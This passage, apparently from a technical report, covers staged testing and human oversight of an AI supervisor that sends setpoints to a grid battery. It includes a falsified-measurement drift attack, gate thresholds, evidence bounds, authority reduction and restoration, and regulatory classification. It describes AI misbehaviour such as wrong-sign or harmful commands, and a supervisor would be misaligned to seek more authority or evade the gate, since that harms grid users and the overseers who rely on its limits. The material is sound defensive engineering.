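The site already compares the reported charge with the metered energy to detect faulty data, and this check would easily catch a sudden jump of 18 percentage points. A slow drift is harder to catch. If the gate tolerates a disagreement of one point per hour, an attacker could add 0.9 points every hour and pass each check. After six hours, the error would be 5.4 points, more than the five-point margin in the active-power pathway. The gate should therefore also check the total disagreement over a day. With a limit of two points, it would detect this drift at the third hourly check. A much tighter limit would cause false alarms because ordinary measurement errors also add up. A 1% meter error over 140 MWh of discharge, for example, accounts for 0.7 points.

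Independent measurements help only if they reach the gate by separate routes. Suppose three sensors in a hot container read 25, 41 and 42°C. If the gate uses the middle value, 41°C, one false reading cannot keep it from detecting the heat. But if all the readings pass through the same computer, an attacker who controls it can change all three to 25°C. Grid frequency is easier to verify because it is nearly the same across a wide area, and the site's relays and inverters each measure it. A cell's temperature is local, so an independent check requires another sensor with its own wire.

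A measurement can also mislead people without any attack. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (2022) describes commissioning tests at a Canadian utility in which a breaker closed while the voltages on its two sides were out of phase. One generator tripped, and the crew found a configuration error in its speed control that seemed to explain the trip. They thought the breaker had closed at a slightly wrong angle, did not consider that the voltages might be half a cycle apart, and went on to another synchronising test. A voltage sensor connected the wrong way round can cause such an error, because the relay measures a perfect match when the voltages are exactly opposed. A second, separately wired voltage measurement would reveal the reversed connection.

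Engineers have to decide beforehand how the gate should respond when two measurements disagree, because the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. The gate could use the lower charge reading when the battery is discharging and the higher one when it is charging. That protects the battery, but an attacker who can falsify either reading could then stop the site from delivering power. If the grid needed the 60 MW at 18:00, this would cause a shortage even though the attacker had sent no commands.

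## What must be shown before an AI supervisor is given more authority?

The site's limits, fallback settings and rules for conflicting measurements can appear correct in the design and still fail in operation. An owner therefore has to test the whole arrangement before the AI supervisor moves from recommending setpoints to sending them. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to test first on infrastructure built for testing, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in production. For the example site, this advice leads to five stages.

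### From recorded data to live control

The easiest test is a replay of past data. The supervisor receives last year's measurements, forecasts and prices in order, and issues a command for each of the year's 105,120 five-minute intervals. At ten seconds per decision, one computer needs about 12 days. The command gate checks every command as it would on site, so a replay exposes malformed messages, wrong signs and requests above the limit. The supervisor must receive only the information operators had at the time, such as the forecast price for 18:00 rather than the actual price. A language model should also be tested on a year after its training data ends, because otherwise that data may include the price spike it is supposed to predict.

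A recording does not respond to the supervisor's commands. Suppose operators began discharging the battery at 60 MW at 18:00, but the supervisor would have waited until 19:00. The recording still shows the charge falling from 70% to about 41%, so at 19:00 the supervisor plans from 41%, although under its own commands the battery would still be at about 70%. Engineers can recalculate the charge from those commands, but cell temperatures and the grid's reaction are much harder to reconstruct.

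Simulating the response of the plant and grid to each command can reveal growing swings, exhausted energy budgets and poor responses to disturbances that the site has never recorded. Engineers can also freeze a temperature reading or switch off six inverters to see what happens. The main weakness is that the simulator and the gate can share the same wrong assumptions. If both use a battery model that omits the 8% discharge losses, the simulated battery stays above its floor while the real one would fall below it. Different people should build the two models. Belter and Głąbowski add that a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with live data, predicts an action's effects but does not determine whether to allow it. Engineers still have to write the pass criteria.

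Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real gate, plant controller and relays to a simulated grid. A computer calculates voltages and currents in real time and sends them to the devices, then feeds the devices' responses back into the simulation. This stage finds faults in firmware, timing and message formats. For example, a plant controller might read a command for 60 MW as 60% of available power. It would deliver the correct 60 MW with every inverter working, but only 54 MW with four out of service.

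Real devices cannot run faster than real time. Testing 300 disturbances at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, but testing a year of ordinary commands would take a year. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects do not need modelling. A laboratory is also unlikely to have 40 inverters or a container of hot battery cells.

The supervisor then runs alongside the operators on live data. It sends commands to the gate, which records and withholds them, so they have no effect on the plant, as in a replay. This stage shows how the supervisor handles late data, lost messages and days unlike any in the recordings. Operators should not see the proposed commands at first, because they might follow them, and comparing their decisions with the supervisor's would then be of little use.

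Limited live control is the first stage in which the supervisor acts, perhaps with no more than 10 MW of charging or discharging and with staff on site. Mistakes have small effects at that power, but some faults stay hidden. At 10 MW, the cells produce only about one sixty-fourth of the heat they produce at 80 MW. The solar plants that began to oscillate above a certain output would also have passed a test at low power, so each increase in the limit is a new test.

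### Entry and exit criteria for the example site

The criteria below are illustrative. A near-trip is a measurement that comes close to a trip limit, such as a cell temperature within 3°C of the point at which the BMS disconnects the cell. A harmful command is one that would break a battery limit, require protection to act or move power in a direction the operator's plan forbids.

| Stage | To enter | To leave |
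|---|---|---|
| Replay | Written limits and a written definition of a harmful command | A full year of data; the gate stops every harmful request; engineers have explained each one |
| Simulation | The simulator reproduces recorded plant responses to within 5% | 300 different disturbances with no harmful request and no growing swing |
| Hardware in the loop | The same firmware and settings as the site | 300 forced handovers to the fallback controller without a failure; every relay trips as it did before |
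| Alongside operators | Data links and clocks checked on site | 30,000 commands with no harmful request; fewer than 1% rejected, each for a known reason |
| Live control at 10 MW, then 30 MW, then 80 MW | Trained staff who can withdraw the supervisor; fallback tested on site | At each limit, 30 days with no harmful request, no near-trip caused by a command and four successful handovers; higher earnings than a conventional scheduler under the same limits |

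After the replay, the criteria count harmful requests even when the gate stops them. If the gate blocks fifty wrong-sign commands, the supervisor still fails, even though the gate worked. The earnings criterion is needed because a supervisor that always repeated the operator's default would cause no rejections or near-trips but would also be unnecessary.

The 300 laboratory handovers take about 100 hours at 20 minutes each. If none fails, the owner can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% would fail under those conditions. The 12 live handovers are too few to support such a claim, since all 12 would still succeed 5% of the time if the true failure rate were 22%. They do confirm that the wiring and settings on site match those in the laboratory.

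### How many harmless commands are enough?

Suppose each command has a probability p of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance that n commands in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 commands are harmful, the supervisor must issue about 30,000 without a harmful one. At one command every five minutes, that takes 104 days.

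The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every harmful command. If they catch only 70% of them, the trial needs about 43,000 commands, or 149 days. With full detection, finding one harmful command raises the bound to about 4.74/n, and supporting the same claim then takes 47,400 commands, or 165 days.

The owner has to fix the length of the trial and the permitted number of failures beforehand. A supervisor whose true rate of harmful requests is exactly 1 in 10,000 commands has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-command trial. If the owner restarted the trial after each failure, that supervisor would have a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. Even a supervisor three times better than the target, with a rate of 1 in 30,000, has only a 37% chance of passing. Planning for 47,400 commands with one failure allowed would raise this to 53%.

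A controller could pass the trial and still make about ten harmful requests a year, because the site sends about 105,000 commands a year and the trial permits a rate of 1 in 10,000. Showing that the rate is below one a year would take three years without a harmful request. The earlier risk calculation assumed 0.05 demands on protection a year, and confirming that figure by observation would take 60 years without a demand. Fifty sites could collect 60 site-years in about 14 months, but their records are not independent if they share a model and a price forecast. Near-trips could provide evidence sooner. If one in twenty becomes a demand, it would be enough to show fewer than one near-trip a year, which takes three years without one, but the one-in-twenty ratio would also need evidence.

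Commands at a single site are not independent either. If a bad weather forecast can cause the supervisor to issue bad commands for a whole day, 104 days count as 104 trials, not 30,000. The bound is then about 2.9% of days, or ten bad days a year.

#### Rare disturbances

A low average rate of harmful commands can hide a complete failure in rare conditions. Suppose the grid has four severe disturbances a year and each lasts for two commands. A supervisor that gave a harmful command every time would give eight a year, or about 1 in every 13,000 commands, which would meet the target of 1 in 10,000.

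A 104-day trial also has a 32% chance of containing no such disturbance. Even if the trial contains two and the supervisor handles both, its failure rate per disturbance could still be as high as 78%. Evidence about disturbances must therefore come mostly from simulation and hardware tests. If the supervisor handles 300 independent cases without failure, the upper bound on its failure rate falls to about 1%, but only for disturbances like those the engineers thought to simulate.

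### Which changes cancel earlier evidence?

A trial tests one version of a supervisor at one site, so the command count restarts at zero with each new version. If the owner installs a new model every month, each version issues about 8,640 commands, and even a perfect record cannot show an error rate below about 1 in 2,900.

This conflicts with the advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC to continuously refine models with new plant data to improve their precision, though they also recommend validating models in simulation before deployment. Frequent updates suit a forecast that an operator reads, but they are harder to justify for a supervisor whose authority depends on its record. Leaving the model unchanged is also risky, because the same guidance warns that models can drift, becoming less accurate as conditions move away from their training data. Permission to act should therefore expire, perhaps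 after a year, even if nobody has changed anything.

| Change | Why it matters | Evidence to collect again | Evidence that still stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version, instructions or forecast source | The supervisor may choose differently from the same data | Every test of the supervisor's choices | Tests of the gate, fallback controller and protection |
| New or moved sensors | The same number may describe a different condition | Data checks, running alongside operators, live control | Handovers that do not use those readings |
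| New firmware in an inverter, the plant controller or the BMS | The same command may have a different effect | Hardware tests, handovers, live control | Replay |
| Changed grid connection | The same power change may move voltage further | Grid simulation, relay settings, hardware tests, live control | Tests of message formats and battery limits |

A supplier can replace a hosted language model under the same name, without any action by the owner. The contract should fix the version and require notice of any change. CISA and ASD's ACSC also suggest requiring vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

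Cancelling evidence so readily may lead owners to delay security updates, which would be bad given how attackers used weak device settings in Poland. An owner can avoid this by installing the update at once and limiting the supervisor to recommendations until the tests are complete. Waiting for the tests then costs some trading revenue but does not leave a known weakness open.

Comparing a new model with the old one can shorten the review. Suppose both models receive the same 30,000 sets of inputs and their outputs differ by more than 1 MW in 2% of cases. An engineer can examine those 600 cases in 20 hours, at two minutes each. In the remaining cases, agreement lets the old model's record count as some evidence for the new one, but it gives no information about conditions neither model has met.

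### Who may reduce authority, and who may restore it?

An operator on shift or a technician working at a container should be able to reduce the supervisor's authority immediately, without first proving that something is wrong. The grid operator should be able to instruct the site to do so. The gate should reduce authority automatically when the supervisor crosses a fixed threshold, such as three rejections in 12 commands. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend thresholds of this kind for returning to non-AI control. The supervisor may request less authority for itself, but never more.

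Reducing the supervisor's authority needlessly costs little. In the earlier trading example, a conventional scheduler earned $19,400 a day within the supervisor's limits. If the supervisor earns 5% more, each day without it costs $970. The wrong-sign command that ran for 41 minutes caused a shortfall worth $16,400, so preventing one such error would cover the cost of about 17 days without the supervisor.

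Restoring authority should take longer and involve someone who did not make the original mistake. At the example site, the plant operations manager decides after reading the log and the results of any repeated tests. The protection engineer must also agree if a relay or the BMS was involved. Traders should have no part in the decision because they gain when authority is restored quickly, and the vendor should not be able to switch functions back on remotely. The guidance likewise advises contracts that let the operator control when AI features are turned on and off.

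Authority can be reduced partially, for example from 80 to 30 MW, or from adjusting the setpoint to recommending it. After a serious error, authority should return one step at a time, with another period of live testing at each limit.

### What binds an operator now?

In North America, NERC's reliability standards bind a plant's registered owner and operator, whatever software they use. A 100 MW battery connected at 100 kV or more is normally large enough to be covered. TOP-001 requires the plant's operator to follow the transmission operator's instructions unless they are physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. If the AI supervisor kept discharging the battery after an instruction to stop, the operator would be in breach. VAR-002 covers automatic voltage control, and PRC-005 requires maintenance of protection equipment. The ride-through standard also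 applies, but NERC's white paper on AI is only advisory.

Cyber security duties grow with the amount of generation under one control centre. At 1,500 MW in a single interconnection, which fifteen sites like the example would reach, the centre's systems move from the low-impact to the medium-impact category. CIP-010 then requires the owner to keep a record of the software installed on the covered systems and to verify security controls after that software changes. A new model version on such a system would probably count as a change.

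UL 9540 is a safety standard for complete energy storage systems, and NFPA 855 covers their installation, including spacing, fire detection and emergency planning. They become binding when a state or local fire code adopts them, or when a permit or contract requires them, so the owner has to check which edition applies. Complying with them does not show that an AI supervisor makes good decisions. A UL 9540 certificate covers equipment with particular controls and limits, which is another reason not to change the battery management system to suit the supervisor.

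Standards for AI and functional safety are less mature. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes using non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that an AI controls, as the example site does. It is a technical report, so it contains methods and explanations but no requirements to certify against. BSI, the British standards body, lists it as current.

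ISO/IEC is preparing a more detailed technical specification, TS 22440. The proposed scope of its second part again includes conventional safety functions around an AI system. The third part, which covers examples of application, was still a committee draft when voting closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record at the Serbian standards institute. For now, an owner has to rely on established standards such as IEC 61508 for the protective functions, and on its own tests for the supervisor.

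#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, logging and human oversight on high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for electricity supply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), that date does not depend on the completion of technical standards. Companies that use AI already have a lighter duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it.

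A high-risk system already in service on that date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An owner who regularly replaces the model could lose this exemption, although it is unclear how much retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include some municipal utilities, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

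The same briefing says the Commission's draft guidelines would limit the category to operators that a government has designated as critical entities. A company with a single 100 MW battery might not be designated. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at the example site.

### Is an optimiser outside protection a safety component?

Under the amended Act, a system can be a safety component because its purpose is to prevent or reduce a risk, or because its failure would endanger people or property. The Act excludes systems used solely for non-safety tasks, such as performance optimisation and automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

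The AI supervisor's intended purpose favours excluding it from the category of systems with a safety function. Under the European Union's explanatory recital, the provider determines that purpose, and working inside a regulated product does not by itself give an AI system a safety function. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* excludes a system that optimises the grid by forecasting demand, because other equipment handles the core safety functions. It also excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines whose existing safety systems keep working independently, and a forecast of grid imbalances, although a faulty forecast could affect grid stability.

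However, most of the excluded electricity examples only forecast, warn or recommend. The Service Desk's road examples suggest that acting makes a difference, because a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, while one that analyses traffic without triggering changes is not. A supervisor that sends setpoints is closer to the system that adjusts the lights. Its failure could also affect people outside the plant, for instance if fifty sites charged during a shortage and the grid operator had to disconnect customers. Independent protection does not remove all the added risk, since ten times as many demands on it still means ten times as many harmful events.

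The disagreement is largely about whether to judge a failure on the assumption that the other safeguards work. A supervisor that overheats cells endangers people if nothing else intervenes, but if the battery management system is working, the result is a disconnection. The pipeline example suggests that the Commission would take independent safeguards into account. If so, the active-power pathway at a single site is probably not a safety component, provided the owner can show that the protection is independent.

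The relay pathway is harder to defend. According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft guidelines treat controlling or supervising another safety system as a safety function. A supervisor that requests a group of relay settings comes close to doing that, even if an operator approves each change. An owner who wants to avoid that classification therefore has a legal as well as a technical reason to leave relay settings to the selector circuit.

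Extra monitoring tasks could also change the classification. The Service Desk includes anomaly detection that supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but excludes anomaly detection whose results an operator checks to inform a decision. Many real systems would fit both descriptions.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, before lawmakers adopted the amended definition. The Commission states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026. An owner who classifies the supervisor as an optimiser before then should record the reasons, including the evidence that protection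 is independent, and review them when the final guidelines appear.
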